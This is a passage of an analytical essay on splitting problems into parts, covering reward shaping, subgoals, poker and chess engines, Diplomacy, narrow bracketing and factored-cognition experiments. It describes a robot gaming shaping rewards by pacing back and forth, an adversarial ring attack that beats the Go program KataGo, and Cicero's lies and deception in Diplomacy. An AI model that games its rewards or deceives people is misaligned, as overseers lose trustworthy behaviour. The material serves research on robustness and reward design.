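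Dietterich nevertheless aimed for the weaker, recursive standard, because a robot that learns to leave a room without considering where it is going next can reuse that skill in other tasks. Designers can choose how much reusability to give up. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that they can pass a subtask the relevant facts about the larger problem, such as the robot's destination. This makes the interface longer and the skill harder to reuse.

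Badly defined subtasks can do much worse than waste two moves. Suppose the robot can also go back, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places, the quickest way to finish that subtask is to walk back out. The robot then goes back and forth between the rooms forever, completing subtasks without reaching the goal.

### Rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

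Designers often add small rewards for progress so that a system learns a long task faster, but these rewards can also backfire. If the robot earns three points for every step towards the goal and loses one point for every move, it can step forward and back indefinitely, gaining one point per round trip.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

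γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The bonuses for successive steps, discounted in this way, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. After T steps, the bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state doesn't depend on the policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that γᵀΦ(last state) shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can give every final state a potential of zero. Either way, the bonuses change every policy's score by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

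For the pacing robot, with γ = 1, a suitable potential is minus three times the distance to the goal. The robot still gains three points for a step forward, but now loses three for a step back.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a loop can still produce a bonus when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the potential is −10, a robot that stands still gets a bonus of one point at every step. The bonuses total ten points after discounting, but every other policy that starts from the same place also gets ten.

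Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward for moving between states changes the best policy in some environments, unless the added reward only rescales the original rewards.

The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change the best policy for the whole task, but this guarantee doesn't cover a subtask that ends at a door. In such a subtask the last term doesn't disappear, because the two doors may have different potentials. Dietterich's charges of 2 and 6 points give the right potentials for the doors, −2 and −6. If every state's potential equalled the best score obtainable from there, the robot could choose whichever next step had the highest expected reward, including the bonus, without looking further ahead.

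Finding such potentials exactly requires solving the whole problem, but rough ones may be good enough. In poker, a tiny model of the game estimated the game's value well even though it played badly. Developers who train AI systems on short steps of long tasks depend on such estimates.

### Subgoals that protect the rest of the plan

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that a subgoal differs in kind from a final goal. Someone who cares only about a cake can let the oven melt once the cake is baked, but someone buying cocoa for the cake has to keep the oven, eggs and milk in good condition, and normally doesn't need to be told this. A subgoal therefore comes with an unstated requirement not to make the other subgoals much harder to achieve.

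A restaurant chef faces broader demands. They don't know what the next customers will order, so they should avoid wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that might be useful. Other chefs are working too, so the eggs have to go back where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that many different final goals lead to similar demands, such as keeping counters clear and telling others what one is doing. If so, developers might build an AI system that respects these demands without giving it a final goal, and it would stay out of people's way and let them correct it.

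The argument fits the drill firm's negotiators, who treated a low unit cost as a final goal. It is less clear that anyone can write such demands down. One commenter on the essay objects that fixed constraints tend to be either so loose that a clever optimiser gets round them or so tight that it can do nothing. The commenter would rather have the system stop and ask a person when an action looks unusually hard to reverse.

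Sometimes the best plan interferes with everything else. A restaurant may be right to close for renovation, even though this prevents every chef from cooking. The chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and the essay concedes that they may not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. A commenter adds that the rules of a good kitchen benefit cockroaches very little.

Another commenter suggests using prices instead of constraints. A planner could put an internal price on oven time, counter space and every other scarce thing, then let each subgoal buy what it needs. Wentworth replies that fixed constraints were only an illustration and that the same idea could be expressed as property rights. Internal prices would handle many side effects well, but they can settle at the wrong level, as the drill firm's $80 did. That price led to an order for which the supplier did charge $80, so nobody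 had a reason to look for the better deal at $60.

Conflict is the hardest case for the argument. In war or law enforcement, the purpose of a subgoal is often to spoil someone else's plans, and each side has to protect its own plans from deliberate interference.

### When an opponent chooses the test

An opponent can also change how much each part matters by influencing which situations arise. Suppose a player wins 95% of the time in nine kinds of situation and 20% of the time in a tenth. If chance picks the situation and all ten are equally likely, the player wins 87.5% of the time. If an opponent can always bring about the tenth, the player wins 20% of the time. If the opponent brings it about half the time and chance picks the situation otherwise, the player wins about 54% of the time.

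Perfecting play in the nine good situations would raise the average from 87.5% to 92%, but would gain nothing against an opponent who always finds the tenth. Raising the tenth from 20% to 60% gives a similar average, 91.5%, and triples the player's success rate against that opponent. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a player will do well against someone who is looking for weaknesses. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into positions they handle badly.

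This also weakens the objection that theorems about computational hardness usually concern only the worst case. Gwern mentions the example of quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than merge sort but much slower on some lists. An attacker who can choose the list can slow a computer that relies on quicksort almost to a stop. In a contest, typical cases are a fair guide only if the opponent can't find the hard ones or lacks the resources to bring them about.

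A rival may have to accept a worse position, or spend money on a market it doesn't otherwise want, to steer toward the part the player handles badly. It also has to know which part that is and be better at it than the player.

### Advice that reaches both sides

A stronger optimiser may also help a player's opponent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that advises a defender but can't tell defenders from attackers, so its advice is available to both.

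The main theorem covers games where two players have directly opposed interests and both know the full table of payoffs. The attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations, but may not be able to find a best strategy unaided. For almost all such games, if the advice always lets the defender find a best strategy, it also always lets the attacker find one.

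The fugitive at the three bridges shows why. The fugitive's best odds for choosing each bridge are hard to guess, but knowing them shows that all three bridges are worth using. The pursuer's odds must then make the bridges equally safe for the fugitive, which gives a simple set of equations to solve. The pursuer should wait at the safe bridge about 40% of the time, at the rocks 34% and at the cobras 26%.

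If the attacker and the defender both played badly before, good advice for both removes both sets of mistakes. The defender gains only if its own mistakes had hurt it more than the attacker's had helped it.

The assumption about the attacker is rather artificial, since ordinary software can find the best strategies for any payoff table of moderate size. Mattsson and colleagues prove a similar result for a more realistic game, in which a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially. The theorem also does not apply if the AI system can advise the defender privately or find out who is asking. Companies already do something like this when they give only vetted users access to their strongest models.

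Information works similarly. Suppose a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one, splitting the treasure if both find it. If neither player is told where it is, each gets half on average. If only the defender is told, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both are told, it falls back to half.

When the players' interests are not directly opposed, even private help can leave the player who receives it worse off. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without help, the defender does best by declining, the attacker responds with a move that suits both players, and the defender gets 3 points. If an AI system privately tells the defender the fact, a correct guess earns the defender one point more than declining, whatever the attacker does. But an attacker who knows about the AI system expects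 the correct guess and switches to another move, which leaves the defender with 2 points.

Public help can be worse still. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI system reveals the truth whenever that helps the defender. If the defender is strong, the system says so, which deters any attack. Attackers therefore take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, and would return to 2 if the AI system could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

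## Experiments with game-playing programs

Researchers can use games to test parts of this theory. The rules stay the same, a few thousand games are often enough to measure a program's strength, and the same program can be run with and without the component that solves parts of the game separately. Poker has provided the most direct tests.

### A coarse plan with finer parts

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has four rounds of betting, and shared cards appear face up before the second, third and fourth.

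Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain how Libratus combines its blueprint, a coarse plan for the whole game, with finer solutions to the later parts. The blueprint comes from a simplified game that allows only certain bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. In the last round, this simplified game sorts the 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Libratus normally follows the blueprint in the first two rounds, where the simplification is slight. From the third round on, it computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand without grouping any cards, and uses the blueprint only to estimate what each of the opponent's possible hands is worth.

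In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. It won 147 big blinds (a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes) per 1,000 hands and beat all four individually. The professionals looked for weak spots, and their bets guided the program's improvements each night, when it computed precise replies to some of the bet sizes they had used most that day.

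To measure how much the finer solutions contributed, Brown and Sandholm ran different versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a margin of error of 15, so the two were about level. The full system won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its closest rivals by only 12 and 24.

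Beating one opponent doesn't prove that a strategy is hard to exploit. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses, on average, than perfect play would against an opponent who knows the strategy and makes the best replies. Brown and Sandholm calculated it in smaller versions of poker for the coarse plan and for several ways of solving the later part separately. The table gives exploitability in big blinds per 1,000 hands for three of their nine test cases. The number of groups shows how detailed the coarse plan was in the part that the program solved again.

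| Method | Shorter game, 200 groups | Shorter game, 30,000 groups | Longer game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse plan alone | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe splitting | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe splitting, strict limits | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Splitting with estimated limits | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

As in the coin game, unsafe splitting, unlike safe splitting, relies on the blueprint's prediction of how the opponent has played. Safe splitting with strict limits improved on the blueprint in all nine cases. Unsafe splitting did even better in eight of them, but in the ninth it produced a strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. This happened with the most detailed blueprint for that game, so using a better blueprint did not prevent the failure.

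Using estimated limits loses the strict guarantee, but it performed better than strict limits in all nine cases and better than unsafe splitting in six. Libratus also uses estimates. It uses the unsafe method once, when it first reaches the third round, and safe methods after that.

The researchers also tested what happens when an opponent bets an amount that the plan doesn't include. A program that treated the bet as the nearest size in the plan had an exploitability of 1,465 big blinds per 1,000 hands. Re-solving the rest of the hand with the actual bet reduced this to 119.

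### Poker with six players

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) explains why the guarantees for two players no longer hold in that game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy may still lose if the other five are not following the same one, as with the shops that prepare for different equilibria.

Pluribus kept the combination of a blueprint and finer solutions. It usually couldn't search to the end of a hand, so it looked a limited distance ahead and then let each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it changed to fold, call or raise more often. Pluribus therefore searched for a strategy that would still work well if the other players changed theirs.

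Pluribus won 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. The standard error was 25, so the result was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Splitting the game worked well in practice even without a proof that it was safe.

### Chess with missing pieces

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results show how much extra material can make up for a lack of skill. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% in normal games.

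In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, in games that Stockfish started with pieces missing. Titotal's rating was roughly 1100 and Stockfish's was 3549, so the standard formula predicts one human win in about 1.3 million normal games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half. Without a rook, it won or drew almost every game, and titotal needed about 50 games to win one. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

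A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back much of the material. This is why the one-point difference looks oddly valuable when a rook is counted as five points and two bishops as six, as beginners learn to do.

titotal's main tactic was to trade pieces. At the start, a player with an extra queen has 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the lead becomes 27 to 18, or 50% more, and fewer pieces are left to set traps with. The side with more resources can therefore sometimes turn a hard contest into an easy one.

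titotal concludes that some resource imbalances are too great for any level of intelligence to overcome. That is certainly true in chess, because a player who starts with an extra queen and makes no serious mistakes will win. But Stockfish is a poor guide to how large the imbalance has to be. Its developers built it for normal chess, and it searches as if its opponent will find the best replies. It therefore has little reason to set a trap that a perfect player would avoid but an amateur would fall into.

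### A program that expects mistakes

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, to measure how much this matters. The program's standard search increasingly focuses on the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi's version stops making that adjustment after it has examined a position a set number of times, so the simulated opponent keeps making the mistakes of a player who hasn't thought very far ahead. The table shows how often each version won against a fixed opponent when playing without its queen.

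| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing the standard search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the results worse. The program got better at finding moves that would work against a perfect opponent, but its opponent was not perfect. With a more realistic model of the opponent, the same extra computation helped a great deal.

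Leela's developers also had to train new networks for odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played badly with several pieces missing, and played as if missing bishops were still there.

The new networks made a large difference. Playing without a knight, an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specialised Leela network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at the same handicap, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost a blitz match by 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight, and lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook.

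People do much better when they have time to think. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes a slow match that Leela, again playing without a knight, lost 4.5–3.5 to Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster. Benjamin won the first two games by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked together.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. In blitz with the same handicap, it had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against members of the world's top 50. Everyone who beat Leela in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97%, so even an extra rook left little room for error.

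The table gives rough estimates of the human rating needed for an even match. The figure for a queen against a knight comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a public challenge in which Jeffery Xiong was the only titled player to finish ahead.

| Leela's handicap | Type of game | Rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| No knight | Slow | 2600 |
| No rook | Slow | 2400 |
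| No rook | Blitz | 2900 |
| No queen, opponent has no knight | Blitz | 2600 |
| No queen | Blitz | Close to 2400 |

VnExpress gives Leela a rating of more than 3600 in normal chess. On that basis, an extra rook makes up for a gap of about 1200 rating points in a slow game but only about 700 in blitz.

Material is also worth more to stronger players. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to someone near international master level, 600 to a decent club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The value of resources therefore depends on skill, and vice versa, as with the drill maker's battery and factory.

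By December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs the results for handicaps ranging from two missing knights to a missing queen and two missing rooks, broken down by the human player's rating and the speed of the game. Leela often overcame huge disadvantages, but according to the post, the figures may overstate its strength. People who keep winning may stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing may stay to try again. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. A commenter adds that people may give up sooner than usual because the games don't affect their ratings.

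The post predicts moderate further improvement, partly from studying each opponent's past games and anticipating that person's mistakes. A beginner in the comments describes how such gains run out. Leela started without its bishops and knights, and the beginner won on roughly the tenth attempt by trading pieces until Leela had so few moves left that the beginner could check each one for danger.

Titotal's games badly underestimated how much a better optimiser could gain, but the gain comes entirely from human mistakes. A person who has plenty of time and keeps the game simple gives the optimiser far less to exploit.

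### A blind spot in Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacking program does not play Go especially well. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Losing that many stones at once usually decides the game. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

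Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training, but newly trained attackers still beat that version 91% of the time. The second repeatedly trained attacker and defender against each other's latest version, and a new attacker won 81% of the time. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and the resulting program lost 78% of the time. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring attack.

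This weakness was not apparent from KataGo's overall strength, because ordinary opponents rarely build such rings. The mistake concerns only one group of stones, but it outweighs good play everywhere else on the board.

Go also offers unusually good conditions for repairing a weakness. The researchers could produce as many examples of the attack as they wanted, and the rules made it clear who had won. An organisation that discovers a weakness during a real conflict may have only one example to learn from.

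### Planning and conversation in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, so a good player has to judge whom to trust and persuade others to cooperate.

Meta's program Cicero separated planning from conversation. As Meta's Diplomacy team explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), it works roughly as follows:

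1. A planning component predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses Cicero's own moves, and moves that it would like the player it is talking to to make.
3. A language model writes messages that fit those moves.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense or would harm Cicero's position.

A short list of intended moves is therefore the main link between planning and conversation. The planner also takes the other players' messages into account when it predicts their moves.

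Cicero played 40 anonymous online games with 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice the human average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Splitting the problem this way was good enough to beat most of these players.

The split also left out the long-term effects of conversation. Meta's team noted that Cicero considered messages only in terms of moves on the current turn, and didn't work out how they might affect its relationships with other players later in the game. For example, a lie that wins a province this turn may end an alliance three turns later.

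Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but mainly through its moves, and was much weaker at persuasion and deception. Its results are therefore better evidence of how far tactics can go against ordinary players than of how much a better negotiator could add.

Later work has split the game differently. Diplomacy players may command many units at once, which makes the number of possible combinations of orders enormous. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones so that two armies don't move into the same province. In the version of the game without conversation, the model outperformed Cicero's approach with 1.5% as much training data.

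Other researchers have dropped the separation between planning and talking. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. The larger models generally did best, though smaller ones could play adequately. But these models mostly played each other, so the results don't show whether a single model that plans and talks would do better against people than Cicero did.

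### From closed games to open situations

Poker, chess and Go all left plenty of room to improve on the best human play. That is weaker evidence about the rest of life than it may seem, because serious players choose games in which skill keeps making a difference. People give up tic-tac-toe once they can always draw, and they don't compete seriously at tossing coins. Decisions in business and politics have not been selected in this way, so more of them may be trivially easy or too unpredictable for skill to help.

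The experiments on splitting apply better to firms, at least as a warning. Brown and Sandholm found the one disastrous case of unsafe splitting because they could calculate an opponent's best reply. A firm whose departments plan separately can't do this. If its method works eight times out of nine, managers may reasonably conclude that it is sound, and learn that it isn't only when a competitor finds the case where it fails.

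Fixed rules also let programs practise almost without limit. Libratus produced its blueprint by playing simulated hands against itself, but nobody has an accurate simulator for a price war or an election. A stronger optimiser could practise in an inaccurate simulator. Extra computation may then make its decisions worse, as it did when Leela searched for replies to a perfect opponent.

On the other hand, open situations allow moves that no board game does. titotal mentions secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But the imbalance of resources can also be far greater than a queen, and the weaker player may be able to bring in allies or refuse to play. We can't learn from odds chess which of these differences matters more.

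## Experiments with people who split problems

Unlike poker programs, which are designed to split a game, people split problems without being asked, even when both parts are on the same sheet of paper. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two choices at once and to look at both before answering. The table shows the options and how many students picked each.

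| First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|
| A: gain $240 for certain (84%) | C: lose $750 for certain (13%) |
| B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Of the students, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are $10 better whether the student gains or loses, so A and D are a dominated pair, which nobody who wants more money should choose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B and C.

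Each popular choice looks reasonable by itself. Option A is worth $10 less than B on average, a price many people will pay for certainty, and D is worth the same as C on average. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses, and here doing both leads to a mistake.

People make this mistake even when real money is at stake. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the test in London with stakes of up to £10. Of the 53 people who made the two choices separately, 28% chose the dominated pair, while none of the 45 who saw the combined options did. In a survey of the American public with large hypothetical stakes, 66% chose the dominated pair when the choices were separate and 6% when they were combined, and more educated people did no better.

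Splitting does not explain every error, though. In another of the survey's problems, 29% of people chose the dominated pair even when they saw the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

### When separate choices must go wrong

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved a theorem about narrow bracketing, which means making each choice as if the others did not exist. They showed that narrow bracketing can lead to the mistake even without the particular habits that Tversky and Kahneman exploited.

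Suppose a coin toss pays $1,000 or nothing, and someone values it at $400, which is $100 less than its average. Now subtract $1,000 from both outcomes, so that she either loses $1,000 or loses nothing. The average is a loss of $500, but suppose she would pay at most $450 to avoid the toss. Someone who knows this can offer her two choices:

1. Take $410 for certain or toss for $1,000. She takes the $410.
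2. Pay $460 for certain or toss to see whether she loses $1,000. She tosses.

She ends up either $410 ahead or $590 behind. The opposite choices would have left her either $540 ahead or $460 behind, which is $130 better in each case.

She loses money because her attitude to the same risk changed when the amounts shifted. She valued the first toss at $100 below its average and the second at $50 above it, a difference of $150. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that for any amount smaller than this difference, some pair of independent choices will cost a narrow bracketer that much. Even if she disliked the risk in both tosses, valuing them at $100 and $60 below their averages, some pair would still cost her almost $40.

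The exception is someone whose attitude to a given risk never changes, however rich or poor they are. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. In the standard theory, such a person either ignores risk or values an amount of money x at

u(x) = −e^(−rx),

where r is a positive number that measures how much they dislike risk. Because e^(−r(x+y)) = e^(−rx) × e^(−ry), the best option in one independent choice stays the best whatever they do in the other. They can safely split their decisions, but Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that these preferences are not the ones that fit people best.

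*Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* states the condition more generally. If the value of two bundles together always equals the sum of their separate values, people make the same choices whether they consider the bundles together or separately. The argument against stronger optimisers depends on the same assumption about payoffs, but most people's preferences about money violate it.

The theorem proves that a costly pair of choices exists, but not that anyone will face it in ordinary life. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have not measured how common such pairs are. However, a single such pair is enough to make a person's decisions as a whole worse than they could have been.

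### How people group their decisions

Choosing A and D shows that someone failed to combine the two decisions. Other answers are harder to interpret, since a person who chooses B and D may have considered both decisions together or may like gambling. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that could show how each person grouped their decisions.

A shopping task illustrates the idea. Suppose a player can spend $12 in each of two shops, and the payoff is the total number of apples multiplied by the total number of oranges. The first shop sells apples at $1 and oranges at $2, and the second sells apples at $2 and oranges at $1. A player who treats each shop as a separate problem buys six apples and three oranges in the first, then three apples and six oranges in the second, for a payoff of 9 × 9 = 81. Buying only apples in the first shop and only oranges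 in the second gives 12 × 12 = 144.

Ellis and Freeman gave people many such decisions, pairing the same shop with different ones. A narrow bracketer buys the same things at that shop every time, while someone who considers the whole problem changes the purchase when the other shop changes. Ellis and Freeman ran one version with fictitious goods and set payoffs, one with investments, and one in which people divided money between others.

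Between 40% and 43% of people behaved like narrow bracketers, and at most 16% behaved like people who combined all their decisions. Many fitted neither pattern exactly. After adjusting for how easily each pattern fits random behaviour, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* classifies 74% of people as narrow bracketers, 13% as combining their decisions and 6% as in between. In an earlier draft, Ellis and Freeman suggest that people use narrow bracketing as a shortcut, because they may not know how to combine the decisions, may not realise how much they would gain by doing so, or may prefer to keep things simple.

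These experiments are good evidence that people overlook connections between decisions, but much weaker evidence about how much a better optimiser could gain in business or politics. The experimenters chose problems in which the parts interact, supplied all the relevant facts, and included no opponent. The cost of the error was also small in the gambles, at $10 on stakes of $1,000, though it was large in the two shops.

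The mistake is also unusually easy to correct in the laboratory, where an experimenter can add up four combinations and print them on a page. The holiday-packing problem has 20 items, which makes too many combinations to print. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people make many real decisions separately when they should combine them. They thought that investors, for example, could not combine theirs without computers even if they wanted to. If they are right, a program could gain an advantage just by adding up the combinations, without any deeper insight into strategy.

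### Ten minutes each

People who bracket narrowly split problems by accident, but other researchers have split them on purpose, to find out how much people can achieve when each does a small part. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea behind this work. You might have 15 minutes to answer a question, for example, and be able to hand up to 100 smaller questions to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can do the same, two layers of delegation provide 10,100 helpers. Factored cognition means answering hard questions in this way, with workers who see only their own part.

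Ought, a research organisation, is interested in how people split problems because a machine-learning system can learn to imitate short, explicit pieces of thinking. Developers might then combine many such pieces to answer questions that no single worker could.

From September to November 2018, Ought tested a simple version called relay programming. It recruited 103 programmers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of maths problems solved by writing code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The next player could read everything, so the relay tested how well people pass on work as much as how well they divide it.

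The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. This suggests that the relay wasted a lot of time, but the comparison is rough, because Ought didn't have people solve the same problems alone, and 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players.

Players spent much of that time reading. One described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes catching up. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on a problem and made real progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody had time to find it. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

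The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That task could be specified briefly, whereas finding a bug often required understanding both the mathematics and all the code.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later trial, Ought (2020) separated the parts more strictly. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges doubted any step, the method rejected the whole claim.

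People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly on 20 of 51 claims. With two layers of argument, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 false claims and wrongly rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Even this modest success is uncertain. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies of 55% to 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

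One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The group were immature adults, but the supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which made the claim sound convincing to anyone who had not read the whole review. The evidence against the claim was scattered through about 5,000 characters of text, and the opposing expert could not find a 200-character quotation that conveyed it.

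In another case, a reviewer was praising a film's artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims were about the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure that people could see it despite a ban in China. Together, they seemed to support the claim that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had spread. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, which couldn't show that a piece of evidence was missing.

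### Can people divide most problems?

One response to these trials is that they failed in the way ordinary work would suggest. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises the customer wanted something slightly different. Replacing the ten engineers with 100 people who each work a tenth as long would probably wreck the project.

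Similar trouble arises with only two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. But the owner doesn't know which details matter legally, and the lawyer doesn't know which ones matter to the business, so together they will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and they still have no general solution.

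When a scheme divides problems repeatedly, a single failure may ruin the result, and the chance of avoiding one shrinks with every sub-problem, as it did with every step of the 20-step plan. The difficult sub-problem may also be hard to recognise. Whoever divides it can leave out a crucial consideration, and the workers below cannot notice the omission because they never see the original question.

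People often divide work successfully, as in production lines, large software projects, and supply chains where each firm needs to know only the specification and price of what it buys. These examples prove that many valuable problems divide well, but they provide little evidence about whether the remaining problems would. The sample is biased, since a company that grows to 10,000 employees has usually found work that 10,000 people can share.

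How finely the work is divided also matters. Participants in the relay had only ten minutes each, whereas most employees spend months learning how their part fits into the whole. People would almost certainly have done better with two weeks each, and could have done almost nothing with ten seconds. A practical scheme could also leave a sub-problem whole if it is hard to split, and give it to one capable worker for as long as needed. This would save many projects, but we could no longer expect every step to be small enough to check easily.

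The players had a plain document and no practice as a team, which may explain some of the relay's failures. Over time they began to label old notes, cross out dead ends and write down the next steps. The person who ran the experiment later concluded that software should hide details the next worker doesn't need, and that each task should begin by specifying what it must return. Ought did not continue the relay, so nobody knows how well a trained team with such software would have done.

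### Incentives or information

Hopes for factored cognition often rest on its imagined workers differing from real employees. Employees may exaggerate their contribution, hide mistakes or protect their department, whereas copies of one helpful worker would share a goal and have no careers to advance. The copies would also need to work out a good procedure only once, while a company has to train every new employee. If conflicting interests cause most organisational failures, teams of copies should avoid most of those failures.

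Economic theory gives this hope some support. Standard models of why firms exist and why markets waste resources depend on people having different interests, and much of the waste in the models disappears if everyone wants the same thing.

People who trust each other still have trouble coordinating. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating which risks they could take. They then replaced the rules with a price. Anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This removed most of the negotiation, even though the housemates had trusted each other to report their risks honestly both before and after the change. From the price, each person could see how bad their risks were for the others, which nobody had been able to work out alone.

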